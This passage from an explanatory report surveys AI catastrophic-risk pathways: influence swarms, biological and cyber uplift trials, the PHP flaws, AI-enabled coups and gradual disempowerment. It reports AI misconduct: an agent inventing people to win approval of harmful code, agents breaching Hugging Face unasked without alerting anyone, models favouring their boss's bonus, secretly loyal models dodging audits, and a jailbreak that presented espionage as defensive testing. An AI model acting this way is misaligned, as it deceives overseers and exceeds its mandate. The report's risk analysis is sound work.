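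Such a swarm can influence a decision without persuading anyone. Suppose 200 people use a town's online forum, and 120 of them support a new hospital. An operator adds 100 personas that all oppose it, so apparent support falls from 60% to 40%. Supporters may then keep quiet because they think they are in the minority, and councillors who read the forum may drop the plan.

The chatbot experiments measured the effect of arguments from a single partner, so they can't show how strongly a false majority would influence people. Schroeder and colleagues say that the impact of AI swarms is not predetermined. A swarm also has to get its accounts past a platform's checks, which Hackenburg and colleagues expect to become stricter as AI improves.

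### What real campaigns have achieved

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes the best-documented recent operations. The company published it on October 8, 2026, after banning two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one Russian and one Iranian.

The Russian group ran a fake research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region but also to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the institute's local staff apparently did not know who they were working for and wrote much of its material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence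 Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on a six-level scale of impact, the first it has disrupted at that level. However, the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors.

The Iranian group invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to editors, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). Real outlets published nearly 100 of the articles. The group's AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

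In both cases, the operators gained most by borrowing the credibility of real people and publications. The comments came closest to mass automated persuasion but achieved the least. AI made the operations cheaper to run but doesn't seem to have made the messages unusually convincing.

This evidence has large gaps. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that the Russian operatives used the chatbot to update their bosses. They had a reason to exaggerate in those updates. Publication and official denials show that a claim spread, but they don't show whether it changed anyone's opinion. OpenAI can also see only its own users, so its reports would miss a group running a downloaded model on its own computers.

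An earlier case shows why checking for false claims is a poor way to identify these operations. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably from China, that posted comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely hold that view, but the operators deceived readers about who was expressing it, whether or not it is true. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the debate.

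### Winning or keeping political power

Automated persuasion would cause a catastrophe indirectly, through a chain of events. In the most familiar one, a party, government or AI company controls the AI systems that many people talk to and uses them to shift opinion. The shift wins an election or discourages opposition. The winners then weaken the courts, the press and later elections until nobody can remove them.

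Control of the systems is the most plausible step, because a company can change its chatbot's instructions without telling anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that companies could also gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access. The size of the shift is more doubtful. A gain of 10 votes in 1,000 is enough to change a close election, but Velez and colleagues found that gain on an issue where few people have firm views, and a rival might cancel it out.

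There is least evidence for the step from a temporary shift in opinion to lasting power. Since most of the effect disappears within months, a ruler who depended on persuasion would have to keep persuading people and keep rivals from doing the same. This makes the chain more plausible for a government that already controls the media than for a challenger. The chain could be completed sooner if many voters began asking chatbots how to vote, or if one provider came to serve most of a country. Regular outside audits would delay it. Velez and colleagues suggest repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions and looking for political changes in its answers, which would be hard to avoid when secretly persuading a whole population.

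### Influencing the people who control critical systems

A second chain of events requires only a few targets, such as engineers who can switch off a safeguard, officials who approve a model, or officers who interpret a warning of attack. An AI system or its user gains regular contact with one of them, changes that person's judgement, and gets a dangerous action approved without anyone else catching the mistake in time.

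When any one of many people can disable a safeguard, an AI system needs to persuade only the most persuadable of them, whereas mass persuasion depends on how the average person responds. Suppose 100 engineers can each disable a safeguard, and an AI system has a 1% chance of persuading each one to do it. If their decisions are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one agrees. If a single supervisor must also agree and is equally hard to persuade, the chance falls to 0.6%. The supervisor would add much less protection if the engineer and the supervisor relied on the same AI system for their information.

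Hackenburg and colleagues mention that misaligned AI could sway the people who audit it. Lack of attention, the main obstacle to mass persuasion, hardly applies here because these people may use AI all day at work. In the UK AI Security Institute's test described in the previous section, an agent invented several people to get a reviewer to approve harmful code. The test shows that an agent may attempt this kind of persuasion, but not that a careful reviewer would give in.

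There is least evidence on whether AI can get a trained person to act against a serious duty. Participants in the experiments were strangers answering surveys, who could lose at most a £1 bonus. An official has colleagues, rules and usually time to think. But an AI system might not need to argue with the official. If it writes the summary the official uses to make a decision, it could change that decision by leaving out one important fact, as in the message to Dana.

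This chain could come sooner than the political one, because it doesn't depend on changing public opinion. It gets closer as officials and AI researchers hand more of their reading and checking over to AI. Organisations can delay it by requiring a second person who has seen the original evidence to approve dangerous actions.

### Destroying shared grounds for belief

People who disagree about politics may still accept the same election count, court finding or medical statistics. In the third chain, AI produces so many convincing fake documents, experts and eyewitnesses that people stop trusting such sources, including the honest ones. When a pandemic or military crisis comes, governments can't get people to believe a true warning, so the crisis does far more harm than it otherwise would. A false story that misleads some of its readers is a much smaller, everyday harm.

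The loss of trust would mainly be a risk factor, since something else would have to cause the catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a war. It could be existential only if people permanently lost the ability to agree on facts and correct mistakes.

Some evidence supports the early steps. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost uncorrelated with how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (r = 0.05). The Iranian operation also got invented journalists into real publications. But AI can also correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than that of the open conversation about basic income.

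Nobody has shown that false material from AI produces general, lasting distrust that would stop a society from responding to an emergency. A laboratory experiment could hardly test this, because the effect would involve whole institutions over many years. Countries also start from very different levels of trust, so a collapse in one would be weak evidence about another.

The chain would speed up if platforms could no longer tell fake personas from real people, or if most people came to rely on a few chatbots whose accuracy nobody checked. It would slow down if platforms could confirm that an account belongs to a real person without publishing the person's name. Some defences are very ordinary, such as an editor insisting on a video call with each new contributor. That would have greatly hindered the seven Iranian journalists, at least until AI could fake the call as well.

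## AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks

Unlike automated persuasion, using AI to make a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers can harm people without persuading them of anything. Biological and cyber attacks are both forms of misuse, and their pathways have the same four steps: an actor intends harm, AI supplies skill or labour that the actor lacks, the attack works, and the damage grows faster than anyone can contain it.

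An amateur who wants a biological weapon mostly lacks skill, while a criminal gang that already breaks into networks mostly lacks staff. Evidence that AI can do the work of a gang's staff is therefore weak evidence that it can teach an amateur to make a biological weapon. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) observes that biological misuse, unlike cyberattacks, has not produced frequent real incidents, so the evidence on AI-assisted biological attacks depends on trials with volunteers.

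### Why biology exams overstate the danger

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about fixing laboratory problems in their own specialties (METR, 2026). But a high score does not establish uplift, which is zero if a person would have reached the same result using a search engine instead of the model.

Exams also leave out much of the difficulty. Specialists write the questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Someone then has to carry out the instructions by hand, notice when a sample looks unhealthy, and try again. Scientists call this practical know-how tacit knowledge because it is hard to put into words.

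Test scores are still somewhat informative. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test questions no longer distinguish between models, but that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult questions thought to matter most for real risks.

Researchers use harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks partly for legal reasons. Bengio and colleagues warn that studying how AI could help with weapons could break national security laws or treaties that ban such weapons.

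### What happened when novices tried

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped lab. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do their five tasks, which were harmless stand-ins for the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

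Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks gives an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success, but the 95% interval is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

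The result is this imprecise because so few people completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would do so. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a finding of "no significant difference" was likely even if AI had that effect.

The gains were much larger on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with a time limit of 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5% for people with only the internet and just over 17% for people with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI also beat experts without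 it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

The two studies used several of the same models, so differences in their tasks and participants, rather than in AI ability, can explain most of the gap between their results. Even on computer-based tasks, novices using the models often did worse than the models did alone. On one molecular biology test, AI scored 49% alone, while novices using it scored 25%.

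Smaller studies are just as mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 30-person Anthropic trial from 2024 that found no significant uplift and a later laboratory test with eight people that found no evidence of uplift. It also lists a trial of Claude Opus 4 in which people with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it.

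### Were the models or the hands to blame?

The laboratory result could mean that book knowledge doesn't make novices competent in the lab, or that the AI of mid-2025 gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations to find out.

A reanalysis looked at one task that began with planning on a computer and ended with lab work. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen suitable materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, so the lab work looked like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had ordered several materials and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. Since 12 of those succeeded, the success rate in the lab may have been 41% instead of 21%.

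If all 60 people who reached this stage had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished the task. This estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been better with their hands. Still, it suggests that better advice alone could have raised the success rate considerably. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and cope better with badly worded questions.

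In October 2026, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported that newer models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute answered biology questions better than earlier ones but struggled to finish a complete DNA design. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also expects people with some university biology to gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and catch more errors. Active Site's results may therefore be a poor guide to what a biology graduate could do with a 2026 model, which is arguably the more worrying case. In September, Anthropic reported five worrying uses of Claude for biology, all by scientists (Gounder, 2026).

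### Safeguards without proof

Developers began adding stronger protections before anyone had shown they were necessary. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's danger threshold. OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT Agent, calling this a "precautionary approach", and Google DeepMind added protections after one of its models triggered an early warning. The main safeguards are filters that check what users ask and what the model answers.

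The statistics support this caution. A trial that would usually miss a doubling of the odds can't show that a model is safe, and waiting for a better trial would leave the model unprotected for months. Unnecessary filters mostly mean that the model refuses some researchers' questions, which is less serious than the epidemic a missing filter could contribute to. The argument is weaker if the filters block a lot of medical research or don't stop determined people.

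The evidence on whether safeguards stop novices is not encouraging. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the novices given AI did not mention any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Some may have had difficulty without mentioning it in their written responses, and the models dated from when companies were only starting to strengthen their safeguards. Filters also give a company a chance to notice a suspicious customer and close the account, which may matter more than any single refusal.

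### Skill, materials and scale

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* argues that amateurs' lack of laboratory skill is not a reliable safeguard against biological weapons. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their co-authors (2026), who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, say that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. Active Site's trial gives them some support, since more than half of the novices learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be hard. But about 94% of participants failed to complete the core sequence. Individual skills seem easier to learn than experts had assumed, but combining them is still very difficult.

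Obtaining materials is a separate barrier. Active Site supplied the equipment and ingredients, but a real attacker would have to get them without attracting attention. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and requests, though Gounder points to gaps in that screening.

AI help with laboratory work can raise the risk of a biological attack even if other barriers stop most attempts. In an invented example, 100 groups each have a 5% chance of mastering the laboratory work and, if they do, a 2% chance of overcoming everything else. The chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%. If AI multiplies the first figure by 1.4, Active Site's central estimate, the chance rises to 13%. If better screening also halved the second figure, the chance would fall to 6.8%, lower than before AI. Governments may therefore get more from controlling materials than from arguing about exactly how much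 AI helps.

Forecasters also expect risk to rise more slowly than uplift. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift. Active Site's data probably rule out an uplift that large for mid-2025 models.

The last barrier is scale. A poison harms only the people it reaches, so killing very large numbers takes a great deal of it and some way to deliver it. A contagious disease spreads from person to person without further effort by the attacker. If every patient infects two others, one case grows to about a million after twenty rounds of infection. A small group could therefore in principle cause a global catastrophe with a pathogen, but almost certainly could not do so with a poison.

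### From assistant to operator

Early evidence on hacking resembled the evidence on biology. In a randomised trial for the UK government, 157 people attempted three simulated cyberattacks, with or without AI, between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder ones, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. AI helped novices most at the beginning, where it seemed to give them enough basic knowledge or confidence to keep going.

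Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group that used Claude to spy on organisations. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Anthropic found that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state and targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that Claude did 80–90% of the work. The group got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing. Qasim (2025) reports that the attackers broke into only a small number of the targets.

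A state-sponsored group presumably had capable hackers already, so AI mainly saved it labour. If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same team can run five to ten times as many operations, provided staff time was the limit. The percentages come from Anthropic, which could see what its own model did but not everything the group did elsewhere.

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI could not yet reliably carry out long attacks by itself, but that assessment was out of date within months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a newer version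 succeeded in 6 of 10. It also became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Shah (2026). The simulated networks had no staff or monitoring software to respond to the attacks, and AISI is now building tests that do. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, so AI can also breach a real company with real defences.

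### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, security researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, with help from AI. Either could let an outsider take control of a server without a password. Researchers at Wiz, a Google-owned security company, wrote that 70% of the internet was affected (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*).

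The researchers had planned to publish details only once a fix was ready, but word leaked and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21. According to Constantin (2026), OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Any lead was short, since Amazon had recorded an attempt to use the flaws on October 17, four days before the fixes. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, describes mass activity soon after the fixes were released. A published fix can also show attackers where a flaw was, which makes anyone who hasn't installed it easier to attack.

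Reports by late October described attempts to exploit the flaws but did not establish that many had succeeded, although many people had feared mass exploitation. Much of the activity that Arghire describes may have failed. Alspach notes that the security firm watchTowr saw attempts to exploit both flaws but did not determine how many organisations had lost control of their servers.

If most of the attempts did fail, the fast response probably helped. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide. But the danger may not have passed, because attackers who get in quietly may wait months before acting, and many servers still run old versions of PHP.

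### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

An AI system that finds a software flaw can help either the owner, who can repair it, or an attacker, who can exploit it. Which side benefits depends on who acts first. Bengio and colleagues mention a competition in which one system, working alone, found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software.

Suppose that after a fix is released, owners install it on half of the remaining vulnerable servers every H days. If mass attacks begin T days after the release, the share of the originally vulnerable servers still exposed is 2^(−T/H).

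| | T, days until mass attacks | H, days to fix half of what remains | Share still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 12 | 3 | 6% |
| AI speeds up attackers fourfold | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Owners also become twice as fast | 3 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Owners also become four times as fast | 3 | 0.75 | 6% |

Speeding up both sides equally changes nothing, because only the ratio of T to H matters. But owners will struggle to keep up, because much of their delay has little to do with intelligence. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent the day of the PHP emergency working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the fix, and how to tell whether it had worked. A hospital also has to check that a repair won't break anything its patients depend on, while an attacker who breaks something can move on to the next target.

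Defenders also have advantages, because they can search their code for flaws before releasing it and can see code that outsiders can't. Access to source code helps because AI is especially good at reading it, and Bengio and colleagues say that its results there don't reliably carry over to systems whose code is hidden. A fixed flaw usually stays fixed, so a company that uses AI to clean up its software gets a lasting benefit. Defenders may well gain more than attackers in the long run, but there is danger in the period when AI finds old flaws faster than thousands of understaffed organisations can repair them.

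### How many intrusions become one catastrophe

Cyberattacks happen every day without threatening civilisation. Most steal data or money, and they affect victims one at a time, so others can still help. A single bad incident could cause $1 billion in damage, which is California's threshold, but it could not cause the millions of deaths in the academic thresholds unless something made many failures happen at once.

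If ten power companies each have a 5% chance of losing their network to an attack this year, and the attacks are independent, the chance that five or more fail is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten depend on the same flawed software and a single attack would disable them all, that chance rises to 1 in 20. The expected number of failures is 0.5 in both cases, so the difference doesn't show up in the average.

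Shared software is the obvious source of such a link, since a single component can spread very widely, as PHP has. AI is another, because an attacker can direct thousands of agents at different targets at once, while a human team would have to choose a few. Mass blackouts would also have to last a long time to kill millions. A utility with good backups can restore wiped computers within days or weeks. If an attack physically destroyed large equipment, or if repair crews lost their own power, telephones and fuel, recovery might take long enough for hospitals, water and food supplies to fail.

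No attack has come close to this. AISI's industrial simulation is relevant because it involves machinery as well as data, but it models a single undefended plant, which is far smaller and easier to attack than a national grid. Ordinary precautions, such as manual controls, spare parts and different software at neighbouring plants, would each interrupt the sequence of events at a late step, whatever AI the attacker has.

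### Comparing the two

| | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Could kill millions if the pathogen spreads easily | Usually financial; mass deaths only if essential services fail together and stay down |
| Speed | Slow to prepare, then spreads over weeks or months | Can reach many targets within hours |
| Capable actors | Probably few, though AI may add some | Many states and criminal groups already |
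| Reversibility | Nobody can recall a pathogen, and the deaths are permanent | Owners can restore most systems, but not lives or stolen secrets |
| Response | Detection, treatment, vaccines, cleaner indoor air | Fixes, backups, isolation of damaged systems |

Cyberattacks are much more likely than biological attacks to cause serious harm in any given year, because many groups have both the ability and a reason to carry them out. Criminals want money, though, so they have little reason to leave victims unable to pay. Few people want to start a pandemic, which would endanger their own families and country. But a biological attack needs to succeed only once, because the pathogen can then spread without further effort from the attackers. The biological pathway is therefore the more serious of the two for catastrophes that kill millions, even though there is less evidence that AI has made it more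 likely.

### Models that anyone can download

Nearly all the safeguards described so far assume that a company runs the model and can refuse a request, watch for patterns or close an account. A company can't do these things when people download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer can't recall it if someone later discovers a dangerous ability.

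In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Safeguards on closed models therefore delay access more than they prevent it. If a closed model becomes able in January to guide a biology graduate through a dangerous procedure, a model without working safeguards may be able to do the same by the next January. Governments could use the delay to improve DNA screening, and software companies could use the closed model to repair old code in the meantime.

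Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this approach resisted later tampering ten times as effectively as defences added after training, though it may remove some of the model's useful abilities. Specialised biology tools get much less attention. One survey they cite found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards.

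Open weights have benefits for defence. A hospital can run a security model without sending patient data to another company, and independent researchers can examine the model for faults. Defenders also do not have to depend on a few large companies choosing to serve them. These benefits are greater in computer security, where defenders need to act in many places at once, than in biology, where most of the public would never use the model to protect themselves.

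Developers can decide whether to release a model by asking how much risk it adds to what is already available. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection had novices use either its new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3, to write plans for recreating a virus. The trial was too small for statistical significance and involved no laboratory work, and Reflection says that laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage. The comparison is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if people can already download an equally helpful one. It works less well for a series of releases, because small increases compound. If ten releases in a row each raise the existing risk by 7%, the risk almost doubles, even though every developer could truthfully report that its own model made little difference.

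## Seizure of power and gradual loss of human influence

Two pathways could end in existential catastrophe with few deaths or none, because people lose power rather than their lives. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group uses AI to seize control of a state without the wide cooperation that rulers have always needed. In gradual disempowerment, institutions slowly come to need people less, and people lose influence over them without anyone planning it. Unlike a takeover by AI systems themselves, neither pathway requires AI that is misaligned in the usual sense.

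| | AI-enabled coup | Gradual disempowerment | Takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Perhaps years of preparation, then a decisive moment | Years or decades, with no decisive moment | Fast or slow |
| Does anyone intend it? | Yes, the plotters | No, each step has an ordinary reason | AI systems pursue it, against people's wishes |
| What the AI does | Obeys the plotters | Serves the institution that runs it | Disobeys |
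| Who holds power afterwards | A few people | Institutions that nobody effectively controls | AI systems |

### Why a coup needs other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that nobody can seize or run a country alone. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to carry out decisions, and workers have to keep essential services running, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but officers refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

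The need for other people's cooperation is a weaker check on seizing power than on keeping it. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* points out that coups have succeeded with very few troops and excellent timing, as long as nobody resisted. Plotters need only a few people to act, provided that many others don't intervene. They need much more help afterwards to collect taxes, police the streets and supply the shops.

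### Could AI do their work?

If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, their refusal to cooperate would no longer stop anyone from seizing power. AI is much closer to doing office work than soldiering. Claude did most of the work in the espionage campaign described in the previous section, and it writes most of Anthropic's code. Holding a capital city takes armed people in the streets, or a great many machines to replace them.

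Plotters might not need to replace an army if they could disable it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a future in which armed forces rely on fully autonomous weapons, and a group with strong enough hacking abilities could disable some of them and take control of others during a constitutional crisis. The post-Mythos essay argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws by itself, makes this feel like a near-term threat. That seems premature, because armies have not yet widely deployed such weapons and they defend their networks.

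Even partial automation helps plotters keep a secret. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 0.5% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the plot has a 0.7% chance of staying secret. If AI does most of the planning and paperwork, so that only 50 people have to know, the chance rises to 78%.

AI could also refuse if developers trained it to reject orders that break the constitution, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules of this kind. An AI workforce with such rules might even be a stronger check than a human one, since human workers can be coerced by threats to their families. But the rules would have to hold even when the person giving the orders has the authority to change them. The attack on Hugging Face is also discouraging, because even the agents that recognised it was outside their task did not alert a human.

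### Loyal to whom?

AI could become loyal to a few people, either openly or in secret. A president might openly order military AI to obey only the president's office. Someone could also secretly train a model to favour one person's interests when it matters and otherwise behave normally. If that model spread through a government, that person could influence every department without the departments knowing.

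Some evidence suggests that models favour a superior even without such training. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models to advise a fictional company on whether to cut spending, for example on a research programme. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the company's operating income reached $9.8 million. Every model was told to be objective, and only the person it reported to varied.

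When projected income fell just short of the target, models that reported to the chief executive raised their recommended cut by 8.1 percentage points of the budget, compared with 4.3 points for models that reported to an outside auditor. So and Imas attribute the 3.8-point difference to loyalty. The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.065), though a comparison that adds models reporting to the board meets it. In a follow-up, the rise was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's own boss and 4.2 when it went to another executive. There was no effect for spending that could not affect the bonus.

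This evidence is modest because three of the eight models showed no significant effect, all eight are well behind today's best, and recommending a budget cut is very different from helping to overthrow a government. Still, it suggests that reporting lines within an organisation can influence whose interests a model serves, even when nobody asks the model to favour them.

Secret loyalty would be harder to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested small models that researchers had deliberately built to be secretly loyal. Auditors who could only question the models rarely detected the loyalty, although checks of the training data worked much better. Those checks require someone who is free to make them. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that senior executives face weaker constraints than other insiders, because they can often override security controls and explain away unusual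 access. Engineers who train the models also have the access needed to instil a secret loyalty, and their actions attract less attention.

People plotting to seize power with AI would have to trust systems that no other humans were checking. If those systems were secretly misaligned, the coup might leave the AI in power instead of the plotters.

### Exclusive access

A group with far better AI than anyone else might not need loyal AI systems inside the government to seize power. It could out-plan its opponents, break into their computers or persuade the public, and its opponents would have no comparable AI to defend themselves with.

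The limited release of Mythos in 2026 shows how such a gap can open. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and gave access only to its own staff, a few customers, and the partners in Project Glasswing. The partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, used it to repair important software. The post-Mythos essay regards this as a sensible precaution and a useful precedent. But the decision also left one private company to choose which institutions could defend themselves, without agreed rules for choosing them.

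The main argument against this premise is that AI capabilities spread. Rivals usually catch up, and even open-weight models have followed within a year. A lead of a few months matters less if a coup takes longer than that to prepare, but it would matter much more during an intelligence explosion, which could keep widening the lead. The spread of capabilities also adds risk by giving many more potential plotters the same hacking abilities.

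Seizing power does not require all of these premises to hold. A president whose army runs on obedient AI doesn't need better AI than other countries have, and a company with a huge lead could manage without secret loyalties, so blocking one route leaves others open. Every route does need AI that can replace or neutralise the people who would otherwise stop it, and that capability is still the least developed of the requirements.

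A successful coup would also become an existential catastrophe only if the resulting regime lasted. Dictatorships usually end because the ruler dies, the generals defect or another country intervenes. AI guards that never defect would remove one of these threats to the regime, and AI that carried out a dead ruler's instructions might remove another. Foreign states could still intervene, unless the regime was strong enough to dominate them as well.

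### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. It first explains why large institutions serve people reasonably well today. People exert some control over institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but they exert more because institutions need them. A company has to offer wages that workers will accept, and a government that starves its population cannot keep an army for long. This second kind of control is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

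Kulveit and colleagues then ask what happens as AI takes over human work in three areas:

- **Economy:** companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper. People earn less, so they have less to spend and companies have less reason to make what they want.
- **Culture:** AI produces more of the news, entertainment and companionship. Ideas can then spread because they hold attention or suit AI-run organisations, even if they are bad for the people who adopt them.
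- **State:** AI takes over administration, policing and defence. The government needs fewer taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has less to fear from their anger.

People might normally use the economy, the state or culture to correct one of the others. Voters can make the state tax companies, workers can finance a political party, and journalists can expose officials. If all three systems come to rely on AI, each of these checks weakens. Workers without wages can't finance the party, officials don't want to tax the companies that fund the state, and AI owned by those companies produces the journalism.

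Humans could gradually lose influence without anyone behaving badly. A hospital that refused to use better AI would harm its patients, and a country that refused might fall behind its neighbours. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that each decision to delegate can be reasonable while the combined effect weakens the institutions through which people challenge decisions.

### A state that lives off AI

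Kulveit and colleagues compare the danger to the one in rentier states, which get their revenue from a resource such as oil and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Here is an invented country before and after it automates most work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total yearly revenue | $100 billion | $300 billion |
| From taxes on wages and workers' spending | $70 billion | $15 billion |
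| From AI companies | $0 | $270 billion |
| From everything else | $30 billion | $15 billion |
| Revenue lost if a fifth of workers strike all year | $14 billion, or 14% | $3 billion, or 1% |

A year-long strike would be a national emergency before automation, but afterwards the finance ministry would hardly notice it. The ministry would also have less reason to fund schools, which once partly paid for themselves because educated workers earned more and paid more tax. A power station for data centres would now bring in more money than a school. If a dry year left too little water for both the farms and the data centres, farmers would protest, but AI would do most of the policing, and the ministry's own AI would advise that the data centres pay for 90% of the budget. The ministry would choose the data centres. Each such choice would be defensible, but together they would leave people with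 less land, less water and fewer ways to object.

The state is also three times as rich, so it could pay everyone a generous income and still build the power station. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in revenue. But it is an incomplete test, because Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, pay tax and serve in the army. Even the most autocratic oil states need human soldiers and officials, so a state that needed none would be new.

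### Ownership and votes

People might lose their jobs but keep their property and their votes. Those who own shares in AI companies would receive profits without working, and companies would still need them as customers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes company-like legal entities for AI agents, responds to the objection that these entities would hasten disempowerment by arguing that the returns from automation will flow somewhere in any case, and that humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

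Property and voting rights protect people only if something enforces them. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a shareholder with no other income has nothing to fall back on if the state takes the shares or lets companies dilute them. People can also keep formal power after losing real influence. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it.

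The British example also supports the optimists. Kings noticed that they were losing power and fought to keep it. If they could recognise the danger and resist, a whole electorate probably could too, although resistance can fail, as it did for Charles I, who was defeated and executed.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) states the worry about property as a condition. It imagines AI that wants resources people hold, such as land and energy. Legal rights protect people only while

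AI's dependence on people + cost of conflict to AI > share of resources people need

Suppose people need resources worth 10 units to live. AI gains 6 units from trading with them and would use up 7 units taking the resources by force. Taking them would therefore lose AI 13 units to gain 10, so the law holds. As AI stops needing people, the gain from trade falls to zero. Taking the resources then loses AI only 7 units, so it becomes worthwhile.

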